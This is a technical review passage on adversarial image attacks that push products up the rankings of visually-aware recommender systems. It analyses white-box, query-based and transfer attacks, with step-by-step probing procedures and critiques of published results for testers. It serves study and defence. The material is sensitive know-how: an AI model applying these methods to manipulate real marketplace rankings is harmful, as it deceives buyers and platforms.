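They conclude that attacks on the ranking are the greater threat. This is clearly true of the insider attack, whose smallest gain was 0.0761. The evidence is weaker for the expert attack, which lost to one of the two category attacks in three of the six tests. Two of the expert attack's three wins were on DVBPR, where the category attack had to rely on a different network.

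PGD lowered the hit ratio of cold items with VBPR on both datasets, but it strongly promoted established products in the experiments by Anelli and colleagues. The reason for this difference is unclear because the two studies used different extractors, categories and items, and only one retrained the recommender.

### Smaller budgets

A change of 32 levels is often visible. Liu and Larson argue that large changes are still realistic, because big platforms can't inspect every photo. *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* objects that users would easily notice the altered images and that the attacks' effect is highly unstable.

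Liu and Larson's tests with smaller budgets address part of the first objection. These tests used 100 of the cold items, so the figures differ slightly from those for all 1,000.

| HR@5 on Amazon Men | Original | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | Budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexRank, insider | 0.0023 | 0.7856 | 0.8180 | 0.8258 | 0.8297 |
| AlexRank, expert | 0.0023 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
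| VBPR, insider | 0.0018 | 0.2932 | 0.3159 | 0.3498 | 0.3599 |
| VBPR, expert | 0.0018 | 0.0008 | 0.0075 | 0.0135 | 0.0167 |
| DVBPR, insider | 0.0007 | 0.0049 | 0.0391 | 0.3706 | 0.7039 |
| DVBPR, expert | 0.0007 | 0.0021 | 0.0088 | 0.0313 | 0.0554 |

The insider attack kept most of its effect at a budget of 4 against AlexRank and VBPR, but lost almost all of it against DVBPR. Even at a budget of 8, its hit ratio on DVBPR was only about a twentieth of that at 32. The expert attack on VBPR also needed a larger budget. At 4, the items ranked lower than they did with their original photos.

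The optimizer's settings may explain part of the difference between recommenders. Adam typically moves a pixel by no more than about the learning rate in one step. The insider attack used a learning rate of 0.0001 for AlexRank and VBPR, and 0.001 for DVBPR. For the first two, a pixel would need about 1,250 steps in the same direction to change by the full 32 levels. If the runs were shorter than that, no pixel reached the limit, and a longer run might have done more damage. Recording how many pixels end up at the limit would show whether this happened.

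The Tradesy results are less reliable. With original photos and AlexRank, the 100 items had an average HR@5 of 0.0054. Even if the other 900 items scored zero, the average for all 1,000 would be 0.00054, but the published value is 0.0003. Something besides the choice of items must have differed between the two tests. At a budget of 32, the expert attack on VBPR lowered the hit ratio from 0.0025 to 0.0009 for the 100 items but raised it from 0.0022 to 0.0048 for all 1,000. This reversal supports the complaint about instability, at least for the expert attack.

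Liu and Larson also varied the length of the user and item vectors and found signs that shorter vectors make a recommender more vulnerable. This may be because short vectors leave less room for users to differ, so a single photo can suit more of them.

### A higher average score can win no places

In the main results, prediction shift is a poor predictor of the hit ratio. With VBPR on Amazon Men, the insider and expert attacks raised the average score by almost the same amount, 3.27 and 3.16, but the insider's hit ratio was 18 times as high. With AlexRank, the hit ratios differed by a factor of 230. AlexRank's average score depends only on the photo's distance from the point $m$, so both attacks must have brought the photos about equally close to it on average. The hit ratios could then differ this much only if rival items' scores were very close together or the gains were spread very unevenly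 among users.

The insider attack on VBPR with Tradesy had an even stranger result, because the average score fell by 0.79 while the hit ratio rose from 0.0022 to 0.0783. For VBPR, this change in average score, called prediction shift, equals the change in the insider's objective divided by the number of users, so the optimizer ended with a worse photo by that objective than it started with. Mini-batches, which use only some of the users at each step, could have caused this. Keeping the best photo found so far would have prevented it.

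An example with three users shows how the attacker can lose places through the choice of objective. The threshold is again the fifth-best rival's score, and the attacker has found two possible photos.

| User | Threshold | Original score | Photo A | Photo B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6.0 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Ben | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Chloe | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Average score | | 2.13 | 3.40 | 2.60 |
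| Top-five places | | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An attack that maximizes the sum of scores chooses photo A, which puts the item in nobody's list. Most of the gain goes to Anna, whose score is still below her threshold. Photo B raises the average much less but puts the item in both Ben's and Chloe's lists. The exponential objective for DVBPR would favour photo A even more strongly, because Anna's score of 5.6 dominates the sum.

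### Objectives that count places

PGD can't maximize the hit ratio directly. The hit ratio changes only when a score crosses a threshold, and its gradient is zero everywhere else, which gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. Ling and colleagues define their attacker's goal as the hit ratio minus a penalty for visible distortion, but they train the attack with smoother losses.

Xian and colleagues replace the jump at the threshold with a sigmoid curve. With $s_u$ for the item's score and $t_u$ for the threshold, their objective is

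$$\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U} \sigma(s_u - t_u) .$$

They apply it to stored features, but it works just as well with pixels. Each user's gradient now has the weight $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, where $z = s_u - t_u$. This weight is 0.25 at the threshold and about 0.018 at a distance of 4 on either side. The attack therefore concentrates on users for whom the item's score is near the threshold. It largely ignores those for whom the score is far above the threshold, whose lists already include the item, and those for whom it is far below. Because VBPR's thresholds stay fixed during the attack, a tester has to compute them only once.

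The sigmoid alone does not fix the three-user example. Photo A gets a value of 0.39 and photo B gets 0.36, so the attack would still choose photo A. The curve is too gradual for these scores and gives Anna's near miss almost as much value as a place in Ben's list. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems (2020)*, which promotes items with fake users instead of photos, includes a width $b$ in its sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x/b})$. With $b = 0.1$, photo A gets 0.02 and photo B gets 0.54, so the attack would choose photo B.

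If the curve is too narrow, the attack can't begin on a cold item. When the item starts 4 points below every threshold and $b$ is 0.1, for example, all the weights are practically zero. A tester could start with a wide curve and narrow it during the run, or maximize the sum of scores first and switch once the item approaches some of the thresholds. The right width depends on the recommender's score scale, so the tester has to set it from the measured gaps between $s_u$ and $t_u$.

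The fake-user attack also compares the promoted item with every item in the user's top $N$, not just the last one. The sum of these comparisons is a smooth count of the items still ranked above it. This rewards moving the item from fifth place to first, which leaves the hit ratio unchanged but might matter to a seller.

Even with a suitable curve, a single photo has to raise the item's score for users whose tastes conflict. Xian and colleagues measured each user's influence on the combined gradient by multiplying the relative length of the user's gradient by the cosine of its angle to the total. They then attacked 100 unpopular items, using only the most influential users in the objective. These attacks gained significantly more than attacks that used all users. They attribute the difference to the conflicting gradients that are mixed together when everyone is included. A seller may therefore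 do better by targeting one group of buyers.

Liu and Larson did not try an objective based on thresholds, so their insider results are not an upper limit on what someone with the same knowledge could achieve, particularly with VBPR, where the attack is based only on the average user.

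## Estimating the gradient from scores or rankings

Liu and Larson's insider attack needs the platform's user vectors, which sellers can't see. But a seller can change a photo and see where the item then ranks. Cohen and colleagues use these rankings to estimate the part of the gradient that the seller can't compute. Their attack suits recommenders with a fixed, public feature extractor, such as VBPR and DeepStyle.

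### Probing with altered photos

As before, the gradient with respect to the pixels is $J^{T}x$, where $J$ is the extractor's Jacobian and $x = \nabla_f s$ is the slope of the score with respect to each feature. The attacker has to estimate $x$, which has 2,048 entries with ResNet-50.

The textbook way to measure a slope is to change one input slightly and see how much the output moves. That fails here because no practical photo edit changes one feature and leaves the other 2,047 alone. Standard estimators fail for a similar reason. Natural evolution strategies (NES), for example, needs normally distributed changes around the current input, and the attacker can't choose the feature changes that freely. Cohen and colleagues therefore accept whatever feature changes random pixel noise produces:

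1. Make $q$ copies of the current photo and add small random changes to the pixels of each. These copies are the probes.
2. Run each probe through a private copy of the extractor and subtract the current photo's features, which gives a feature change $\Delta f_k$.
3. Upload each probe and record the change in the item's score, $\Delta s_k$.
4. Find a vector $x$ that explains all the score changes.
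5. Backpropagate $x$ through the extractor and move every colour value one small step in the direction of the resulting sign, as in PGD.
6. Start again from the new photo.

Step 4 is a system of linear equations, one for each probe:

$$\Delta f_k^{T}\,x = \Delta s_k, \qquad k = 1,\dots,q .$$

With 2,048 independent equations, there is exactly one solution. With fewer, there are infinitely many, and Cohen and colleagues take the shortest. If the rows of the matrix $\Delta F$ are the feature changes, that solution is

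$$\hat{x} = \Delta F^{T}(\Delta F\,\Delta F^{T})^{-1}\Delta s .$$

The shortest solution has no slope in directions that the probes never explored, so it adds nothing that the data doesn't support.

For most models the equations are approximations that improve as the probes get smaller, but the probes can't be arbitrarily small, because an ordinary image file can't store a change of less than one brightness level. The equations are exact for VBPR, because its score is linear in the features and $x$ is the user's weight vector $w_u$.

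### An example with three features

Suppose the extractor has three features and the true gradient is $(2, -1, 0.5)$. The attacker doesn't know this and uploads two probes.

| Probe | Feature change | Score change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.01, 0, 0.01) | 0.025 |
| 2 | (0, 0.01, 0) | −0.01 |

The second probe gives $x_2 = -1$. The first gives only $x_1 + x_3 = 2.5$, because the first and third features moved together. The shortest solution splits the sum equally, so the estimate is $(1.25, -1, 1.25)$. Every sign is right, although the first entry is too small and the third too large. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is 0.89, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

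The attack uses the signs of the pixel gradients, and these can be wrong even when the sign for every feature is correct. For example, a pixel might raise the first feature by 1 and lower the third by 2 for each unit of brightness. Its true effect on the score is $2 - 1 = 1$, but the estimate gives $1.25 - 2.5 = -1.25$, so the attack would darken a pixel that it should brighten. A pixel that raises the first feature by 1 and lowers the second by 1 has a true effect of 3 and an estimated effect of 2.25, so the attack correctly brightens it.

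### Why features take fewer probes than pixels

*On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows that the best possible gradient estimate from $q$ probes is the projection of the true gradient onto the space the probes span. When the measurements are exact, this is also the shortest vector consistent with them. If the probes point in random directions in $d$ dimensions, the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient averages $q/d$.

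With 32 probes and 2,048 features, $q/d$ is 1/64, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.125. Using 32 probes on the 150,528 colour values directly would give a cosine of about 0.015. Matching the feature estimate this way would take about 2,350 probes per step, or about 47,000 over 20 steps instead of 640.

This calculation probably understates how good the feature estimate is, because random pixel noise moves the features most in the directions that pixels can easily change. Those directions also contribute most to the pixel gradient.

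A rough gradient is often enough for an attack, so an estimate with a cosine of 0.125 can still be useful. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) ran one FGSM step on ImageNet photos with the correct sign for a random 20% of the colour values and random signs for the rest. The classifier still misclassified more than 60% of the photos.

Cohen and colleagues write that even efficient pixel-based attacks on classifiers need at least tens of thousands of requests. The results of Ilyas and colleagues suggest that far fewer can be enough. Measuring every colour value once for the Inception v3 classifier would take 268,204 queries, but NES needed an average of 1,735 on the photos where it succeeded, and it failed on 22% of the photos tested. Ilyas and colleagues cut the average to 1,117 queries and the failure rate to 4.6% by using the similarity between the gradients of neighbouring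 pixels and between those of successive steps. Any wrong label counted as a success in these tests, which is an easier goal than reaching the top 20 of a large catalogue.

The similarity between steps matters even more for VBPR, where $w_u$ doesn't change during the attack. Cohen and colleagues solve a new system of equations at each step. If a tester kept all the earlier equations, the last of 20 steps would use 640 probes, and the expected cosine would rise from 0.125 to about 0.56. So 640 uploads could achieve more than the published results with visible scores.

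### Turning ranks into scores

Few shops show their scores, but an attacker may be able to see the item's rank. To use the same equations, the attacker has to convert each rank into a score.

If scores across the catalogue followed a known bell curve, the attacker could read the score off the curve, but its width is unknown. Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by noting that all the probes are nearly the same photo of the same item. Their scores therefore fall within a narrow range, and Cohen and colleagues assume that rival items are evenly spread within it. Each place gained is then worth the same amount of score:

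$$s_k = m\Big(1 - \frac{r_k}{N}\Big) + b ,$$

where $r_k$ is the item's rank with probe $k$ and $N$ is the number of items in the catalogue. The attacker knows neither $m$ nor $b$ and needs neither. The constant $b$ disappears when the attacker subtracts the current photo's score. The factor $m$ multiplies every entry of the estimated gradient by the same positive number, so the signs stay the same. Cohen and colleagues set $m = 1$ and $b = 0$, which leaves $s_k = 1 - r_k/N$.

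By the same argument, $N$ doesn't matter either. If the item ranks 120,000th with its current photo, 118,500th with one probe and 120,600th with another, the attacker can use $+1{,}500$ and $-600$ as the score changes.

In early experiments, this rule worked better than a version that assumed the probes' scores follow a bell curve and used the curve's true width, which a real attacker wouldn't know. Cohen and colleagues say this is because the scores don't quite follow one.

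Ranks carry less information near the top of the list, where the scores of neighbouring items are usually further apart. An item in fourth place may stay there with all 32 probes, which makes the estimated gradient zero. Larger probes would help, but they would also make the linear approximation less accurate.

### When only the top of the ranking is visible

A shop may show only the top of its ranking. If the item isn't there, none of the probes produces a visible change, so Cohen and colleagues use a substitute user whose list does include the item.

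Let $u$ be the target user, with $n$ items in her history. The attacker first creates a user whose only item is the one to promote, and picks an item $i'$ from that user's top recommendations. The substitute user $u'$ has the same history as $u$ plus $i'$. Because $i'$ appeals to the same tastes as the promoted item, the promoted item ranks higher for $u'$ than for $u$. It usually still doesn't rank high enough, so the attacker creates another user whose only item is $i'$ and takes several attack steps on that user, until the promoted item appears near the top of the list for $u'$.

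The gradient for $u'$ is slightly wrong for $u$, because it includes the influence of $i'$. Cohen and colleagues assume that each item in a history contributes equally, so that the gradient for $u'$ is an average:

$$g_{u'} = \frac{n\,g_u + g_{i'}}{n+1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g_u = \frac{(n+1)\,g_{u'} - g_{i'}}{n} ,$$

where $g_{i'}$ is the gradient for the user whose only item is $i'$. If $n$ is 4 and one entry is 1.0 in $g_{u'}$ and 3.0 in $g_{i'}$, the corrected entry is $(5 - 3)/4 = 0.5$. Once the item appears in the visible part of $u$'s own list, the attacker drops the substitute and continues with $u$ directly.

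The averaging assumption holds exactly for AlexRank, whose score is an average over the user's items. It is only a rough approximation for VBPR, which learns each user's vector in training. Cohen and colleagues count two additional users for this attack, not including the account for $u'$.

In image search, an attack can be much less effective when the attacker sees only the top of the ranking, because fewer queries return usable information. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021) tests an attack that alters a query photo to put chosen items in a desired order in the search results. It measures success on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the items appear in exactly that order. With ten chosen items, pixel changes limited to 4 brightness levels, and 1,000 queries, PGD with NES gradient estimates scored 0.351 when the whole ranking was visible, 0.295 when the top 50 results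 were visible, and 0.097 when only the top ten were.

*QAIR* (2021) needs far fewer queries, but it only tries to replace the search results with different ones, which is much easier than bringing one particular item to the top. It scores each query by how much the visible list still overlaps with the original. Against Microsoft's Bing Visual Search, it succeeded 98% of the time with an average of 33 queries.

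### Results on clothing and electronics

Cohen and colleagues tested the attacks on two Amazon datasets, Clothing (127,055 users and 455,412 items) and Electronics (176,607 users and 224,852 items). They attacked two recommenders, VBPR and DeepStyle, which both used ResNet-50 features. DeepStyle also takes each item's category into account. Photos raised VBPR's accuracy (AUC) by 23% over plain BPR on Clothing, but by only 2% on Electronics.

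For each combination, they picked 100 random pairs of a user and an item to promote. The black-box attacks used 32 probes in each of 20 steps, for a total of 640 image updates. With partial rankings, the attacker saw the top 1%, which on Clothing is still a list of about 4,550 items. Each cell of the table gives HR@1, then HR@20. Both were close to zero before the attacks.

| Attack | Clothing, VBPR | Clothing, DeepStyle | Electronics, VBPR | Electronics, DeepStyle |
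|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 0.79, 0.91 | 0.73, 0.83 | 0.45, 0.60 | 0.53, 0.66 |
| Scores | 0.43, 0.58 | 0.39, 0.52 | 0.15, 0.27 | 0.18, 0.29 |
| Full rankings | 0.41, 0.53 | 0.42, 0.54 | 0.14, 0.27 | 0.20, 0.29 |
| Partial rankings | 0.23, 0.23 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.47, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.20 |

Hiding the scores made almost no difference. With 100 pairs, a hit ratio near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the gap between 0.58 and 0.53 could be due to chance. A shop that publishes full rankings but hides its scores so gains little protection. Hiding the model's parameters helped much more, cutting HR@20 by roughly a third to a half.

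All the attacks except the one using partial rankings did clearly worse on Electronics than on Clothing, so an attack's success seems to depend on how important photos are to the recommender.

Cohen and colleagues also tried two simple alternatives. One replaced the item's photo with that of the most popular item in its category, and the other blended a faint copy of that photo into the original. Both moved the item up by thousands of places on average, but the hit ratio stayed close to zero. In a catalogue of 455,412 items, an item can gain thousands of places and still be far from the top 20. Liu and Larson's test was much easier, because each item was ranked against about 1,000 others.

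In a test with 64 probes per step and full rankings, the attack moved items into the top 20 soonest when they started in the top 1,000. But 20 steps were enough for most target users even when the item started below 100,000th place.

A real attacker would have to observe a copy of the target user's account, but the simulation attacks existing users directly, so it doesn't show how closely the vector VBPR learns for the copy would match the target user's.

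### Why partial rankings did better on Electronics

On Electronics with VBPR, the attack that saw only the top 1% of the ranking reached an HR@20 of 0.50, compared with 0.27 for the attack that saw exact scores. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 23 pairs in 100. But an attacker who sees scores can work out the ranking of the probes, so the extra information can't have caused the worse result. Cohen and colleagues don't explain the gap.

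With partial rankings, HR@1 and HR@20 are identical in three of the four combinations and nearly identical in the fourth. The attack seems to either move an item to first place or fail entirely, and it probably fails because it can't bring the item into the visible part of the list. On Electronics with VBPR, about half the items reached first place.

A possible reason is that the attack takes more steps. It begins with several steps on the user whose only item is $i'$, and it's unclear from the published description whether these count towards the 20. If they don't, the attack changes the photo more than the other attacks do and uses more than 640 uploads. These first steps may also move the photo in a more useful direction than the target user's own estimated gradient does. The effect didn't appear with DeepStyle on the same data, where partial rankings gave 0.20 and scores 0.29.

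A tester who repeats the comparison should record the number of steps, the number of uploads and the final change to the photo for every attack. Until someone does, the result isn't evidence that showing less of the ranking makes a recommender less safe.

### Why 2,048 probes failed

Cohen and colleagues found that attacks with 2,048 probes per step didn't raise the hit ratio at all, even though more probes should give a better estimate of the gradient and 2,048 should give a complete one. They suggest that the shortest solution from fewer probes generalizes better than the single exact solution from 2,048, which fits one particular set of probes too closely.

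With VBPR, that can only happen if the measurements contain errors. Its score is linear in the features, so any 2,048 independent probes with exact scores would recover $w_u$, and the attack would match the white-box one. But Cohen and colleagues report the failure while discussing the attack on rankings, and ranks are inexact measurements because they are whole numbers and the scores of rival items aren't perfectly evenly spaced.

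Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains how small errors can ruin the estimate at exactly this point. For $n$ noisy measurements of a vector $\beta$ with $d$ entries, the expected squared error of the shortest solution is about

$$\Big(1-\frac{n}{d}\Big)\lVert\beta\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n} ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The first term is the part of $\beta$ that the measurements haven't explored, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. The second is the effect of the noise. With $d = 2{,}048$, the noise variance is multiplied by 0.03 for 64 probes, by 1 for 1,024 and by about 42 for 2,000. At 2,048 the formula has no finite value. Beyond that point, extra measurements help again.

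This happens because the last few probes are close to linear combinations of earlier ones. In the three-feature example, suppose the attacker adds a third probe that changes the features by $(0.01, 0, 0.0102)$, nearly the same as the first. The true score change is 0.0251, but the attacker measures 0.0241 because of a 4% error. The three equations now have the single solution $(7, -1, -4.5)$, whose third component has the wrong sign. The extra probe has made the estimate worse, lowering its cosine with the true gradient from 0.89 to 0.66.

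Nakkiran's formula assumes that the measurements vary equally in all directions, but random pixel noise moves ResNet-50 features much more in some directions than in others, which would make the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues state that the 2,048 equations almost always have a single solution, but the theorem they cite is about matrices of random +1 and −1 entries. If one feature stays at zero in every probe, its column in $\Delta F$ is all zeros and $\Delta F$ has no inverse.

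A tester can avoid the peak by using ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on the length of $x$ when solving the equations. If 2,048 probes work well with this penalty, noise was the problem.

### Choosing between more probes and more steps

With full rankings on Clothing, the attack on VBPR needed 240 uploads to reach a hit ratio of about 0.5 when it used 16 probes per step, and 512 uploads when it used 64. This fits the $q/d$ rule. Four times as many probes double the expected cosine, so each step raises the score about twice as much and the attack needs 8 steps instead of 15.

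The main result is lower than expected from this pattern. With 32 probes and 20 steps, the same attack reached only 0.53, hardly more than with 16 probes and 15 steps. Random variation between sets of 100 pairs may explain part of the difference.

The 20-step cap limits the total change to the image, as projection does in PGD. Cohen and colleagues found that larger steps did worse, so they used the smallest possible step, one brightness level. No colour value can therefore end up more than 20 levels from the original. PGD with a budget of 8 levels would allow less than half that change, but it could run for any number of steps.

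The cap doesn't affect all the attacks equally. In the white-box attack, the gradient for a given pixel often keeps its sign, so the changes add up. With estimated gradients, the sign is often wrong and many of the changes cancel. If the sign were completely random at every step, a pixel would typically end up only about 4 or 5 levels from where it started. Two attacks with the same number of steps can therefore change the photo by different amounts, and comparing them at equal distortion might narrow the gap between them.

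The step cap also limits both the visible change and the length of the search, which a tester may want to control separately. With noisy gradients, a longer search helps because the errors average out. On an offline copy, where uploads are unlimited, the tester can clip the total change to the photo to a fixed budget after each step, run the attack until the score levels off, and report the number of uploads with the result.

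### Segments and the whole population

To reach more than one user, the attacker has to find a photo that works for people whose histories are unknown. To target a segment of users defined by an item they share, Cohen and colleagues attack an artificial user whose history contains only that item. In their tests, they chose the item at random from the promoted item's category and measured the effect on the real users who had it in their histories.

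The first version of the attack on the whole population took one step for each of the 200 artificial users in turn. It failed because each step raised the item's score for one user and lowered it for many others.

The second version chooses its target user again at every step. The attacker sorts the 200 users by how highly each scores the promoted item and attacks the one at a chosen percentile. Of the five percentiles tested, the 25th worked best. This focuses the attack on users who are already fairly likely to receive the item, rather than those with little interest in it. The method roughly resembles an objective that counts how many users' lists include the item, because both ignore gains that would leave the item far below the threshold. Sorting the users takes 200 extra queries per step but no extra uploads.

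Both attacks were much weaker than those on single users. Even with full knowledge of the model, they achieved a hit ratio of about a quarter at most, and segments were easier to reach than the whole population. With partial rankings, the whole-population attack reached 1.6% of 1,000 randomly chosen users, which would be about 2,000 of the 127,055 users on Clothing. A seller might be quite happy with this, since the item would hardly have appeared in anyone's list before.

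### Uploads, delays and the extractor

The attack needs the recommender to score each probe soon after the upload. This is instant in a simulation, but a new photo can take longer to appear on a marketplace. Amazon tells sellers to allow up to 24 hours. Google's *How to fix*, a help page for merchants, gives a typical time of 3 days if the new photo has a new web address and up to 6 weeks if it keeps the old one.

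The attacker has to upload the probes for one listing one after another, so these delays add up. At 24 hours each, 640 uploads would take 21 months, and at 3 days each, more than 5 years. Even the version with 240 uploads would take 8 months at 24 hours each. These figures cover only the wait for the photo to be displayed. The recommender might extract new features sooner, or only when the platform retrains it. Over such long periods, the platform would also retrain the model and competing items would be added and removed, and either could change the item's rank more than a probe does.

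Platforms can also limit the number of uploads. According to Google's documentation, YouTube's API returns an error when a channel has uploaded too many thumbnails recently. Image search is easier to probe because the attacker submits the photo as a query and gets results immediately, but some search services also set limits. JD SnapShop, the Chinese visual search service that *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* tested, returned 50 results per query and allowed each user 500 queries a day.

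The other major assumption is that the attacker has the right extractor. It enters the calculation twice: the attacker uses it to compute the feature changes for the equations and then to carry the estimated gradient back to the pixels. Cohen and colleagues didn't test a mismatch. If the platform had fine-tuned its ResNet-50 slightly, the score might still be nearly linear in the public network's features, and the attack might still work. If the platform had trained its own network, as with DVBPR, there would be much less reason to expect success. (Ling and colleagues assume an unknown extractor and use no queries.)

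Without the extractor, an attacker can still reduce the number of unknowns by changing the photo in coarse blocks. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* searched over a 32 by 32 grid of blocks with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and found that results dropped significantly without this reduction. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so 3,072 is not many more. Hiding the extractor may therefore increase the number of probes by less than the photo's size suggests, although coarse blocks rule out the fine pixel patterns that a gradient through the extractor can find.

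In an offline simulation, a tester can check each assumption separately by adding the platform's real delays, upload limits and list length, and by giving the attack a slightly different extractor from the recommender's.

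## Attacking through substitute models and generated images

A seller who can upload only one photo and sees no scores or ranks can't estimate a gradient by querying the recommender. She can still compute a gradient on her own model, called the substitute, and use it to alter the photo. This is a transfer attack, and it succeeds if the altered photo also raises the item's score on the platform's recommender.

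An attacker can replace either part of the gradient or both. Liu and Larson's expert attack uses the platform's real extractor, but instead of using the recommender's slope, it moves the image's features towards those of a popular photo. If the extractor is unknown, the attacker also has to guess how pixels affect features.

### How well a substitute's gradient works

Let $g$ be the true gradient of the score and $\tilde g$ the substitute's. One full-budget step along the signs of $\tilde g$ changes the true score by about

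$$\epsilon\sum_k g_k\,\mathrm{sign}(\tilde g_k) .$$

Suppose the signs match those of the true gradient for a share $p$ of the colour values, and matches are no more common where the gradient is large. The attack then achieves $2p-1$ of the true gradient's gain. It gains nothing at 50% agreement, a tenth of that gain at 55% and a fifth at 60%. A fifth was enough to fool a classifier on most photos in the ImageNet test by Ilyas and colleagues, but a cold item that starts far below the top 20 needs more.

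Extra PGD steps can make transfer worse. In the earlier two-pixel example, the $\max$ unit turned on when $2x_1+x_2$ passed 1.55, and PGD exploited it to reach a score of 3.7, compared with 1.9 for FGSM. Suppose that model is the substitute, and the platform's model is identical except that its unit turns on at 1.80. PGD's photo, $(0.60, 0.60)$, then scores only 1.2 on the platform, while FGSM's photo, $(0.60, 0.40)$, scores 1.4, because PGD chose its pixel values to exploit the substitute's lower threshold.

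Tests on DVBPR give the clearest measurements of how a mismatched extractor affects an attack. Liu and Larson's category attacks, prepared on AlexNet, gained far less on DVBPR than the expert attack, which used DVBPR's own network. The expert attack also had a different objective, so the mismatch may not explain the whole gap. Merra's photos, made to fool ResNet-50, had no reliable effect on DVBPR.

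### Redrawing the photo with a diffusion model

Several newer attacks use a diffusion model to generate a new version of the photo instead of adding noise directly to its pixels. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images, and it can produce a natural-looking picture by starting from a noisy one and removing the noise in steps. The attacks aim to produce an image that looks like an ordinary photo but has different features from the original.

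Chen, Yuan and colleagues introduced one such attack, IPDGI, in *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion*. IPDGI assumes that the attacker knows the extractor, here a ResNet-152, and can see the catalogue's photos and which items are popular.

1. Sort the catalogue's photos into clusters by their features. The most popular item in the target's own cluster supplies the reference photo.
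2. Start from random noise and adjust it until the extractor's features for the altered photo approach those of the reference. Scale the result to the budget.
3. Mix this perturbation with ordinary random noise and add the mixture to the original photo.
4. Remove the noise with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, steering each step towards the original photo.

The attack gradient is used only in step 2, where it comes from the extractor, as in the expert attack. Step 4 uses the gradient of the distance to the original photo instead. It doesn't check the features, so the diffusion model may remove part of the perturbation along with the noise. The printed formula adds the distance gradient, which would push the image away from the original, so implementations should subtract it.

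Chen and colleagues trained the recommenders on clean photos and then replaced the photos of unpopular items, so this is an evasion attack. Their baseline, AIP, is Liu and Larson's feature-matching attack with a budget of 32. The table gives the exposure rate in the top five, which is the same as the hit ratio.

| Dataset and recommender | Original photo | AIP | IPDGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Beauty, VBPR | 0.0095 | 0.0091 | 0.0149 |
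| Amazon Beauty, DVBPR | 0.0153 | 0.0153 | 0.0171 |
| Amazon Beauty, AMR | 0.0183 | 0.0173 | 0.0187 |
| Amazon Baby, VBPR | 0.0180 | 0.0160 | 0.0187 |
| Amazon Baby, DVBPR | 0.0170 | 0.0168 | 0.0180 |
| Amazon Baby, AMR | 0.0157 | 0.0153 | 0.0165 |

IPDGI beat the original photo in every row, and for lists of 10 and 20. But the gains are small. The 57% increase in the first row amounts to about 47 more users out of 8,787 for the average attacked item. In the other rows the gain is 4 to 16 users. Across all 18 comparisons the median increase is about 3%.

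Gains of this size are hard to tell from chance because the Baby results are averages over only six items and a larger budget didn't always give more exposure. Budgets of 32 and 64 gave more exposure than 128, although 256 gave the most.

The accuracy figures raise another doubt. For VBPR on Amazon Beauty, NDCG was 0.0306, 0.0468 and 0.0715 for lists of 5, 10 and 20. These values are close to the 0.029, 0.045 and 0.070 (approximately) that would result from randomly ordering 101 items, one of them the user's test purchase. Chen and colleagues state that they ranked all 1,480 items, in which case the recommender was much better than chance and the match is a coincidence. But if the code compared each purchase with only 100 other items, a common shortcut, the recommender had learned almost nothing. The ranking code is therefore the first thing to check in a replication.

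The evidence on image quality is stronger. Chen and colleagues measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the network features of two sets of images and is 0 when their distributions match. On Amazon Beauty, it was 14 for IPDGI and 115 for AIP. IPDGI's default budget of 16 was half of AIP's, which may explain part of the gap. FID is also a poor measure for the Baby data, because six photos are far too few to estimate a distribution.

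A fair test of the diffusion step would give the expert attack the same reference photo and compare the two attacks when their changes are equally visible. Otherwise, the better reference could explain the whole improvement. *SC-DAG* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also changes both the choice of reference and the way the image is altered. It chooses a reference that balances popularity against similarity, and uses segmentation to concentrate the changes on meaningful regions of the picture. The researchers report that it promotes items better than earlier attacks.

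### Borrowing a popular product's style

*Attacking Visually-aware Recommender Systems with Transferable and Imperceptible Adversarial Styles* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack based on style transfer, which gives one picture the colours and textures of another while keeping the objects in place. According to Ling and colleagues, who call the attack SPAF, it transfers the style of popular items to the photo of the item being promoted.

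In SPAF, the attacker trains a component named StyleBPR, so the gradient appears to come from the attacker's own preference model rather than the platform's. A decoder turns altered features back into a picture. Training the decoder took Ling and colleagues about 18 hours per dataset on one graphics card.

A change of style affects large areas of the photo, so different extractors may respond to it in similar ways. There is less reason to expect this with pixel noise fitted to one network. A seller could also restyle a photo openly, as part of an ordinary cover design.

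### Using real interactions to steer the image

Ling and colleagues' own attack, AUV-Fusion, assumes no knowledge of the extractor or the recommender. It adds no fake user histories. From the real histories of some users and the photos of the items in them, it computes vectors that describe what users like. A small network converts these vectors into a perturbation of 3,136 numbers.

The attack adds this perturbation to the photo's latent representation, a compressed version produced by an encoder, rather than to its pixels. The latent is the same size as the perturbation. The attack also adds noise to the latent, removes the noise with a 50-step diffusion process, and decodes the result into a new photo.

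The training loss has three terms. Two keep the new photo close to the original, one by comparing CLIP features and the other by comparing image structure with SSIM. The third rewards a small angle between the new photo's features and the user vectors. An off-the-shelf network such as ResNet serves as the substitute extractor that computes those features, and the gradient runs from it back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the small network. The loss doesn't use the target's score, and there is no limit on the change to each pixel.

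Ling and colleagues attacked the ten items with the fewest interactions in each dataset. Their baselines were SPAF and the insider and expert attacks with a budget of 32.

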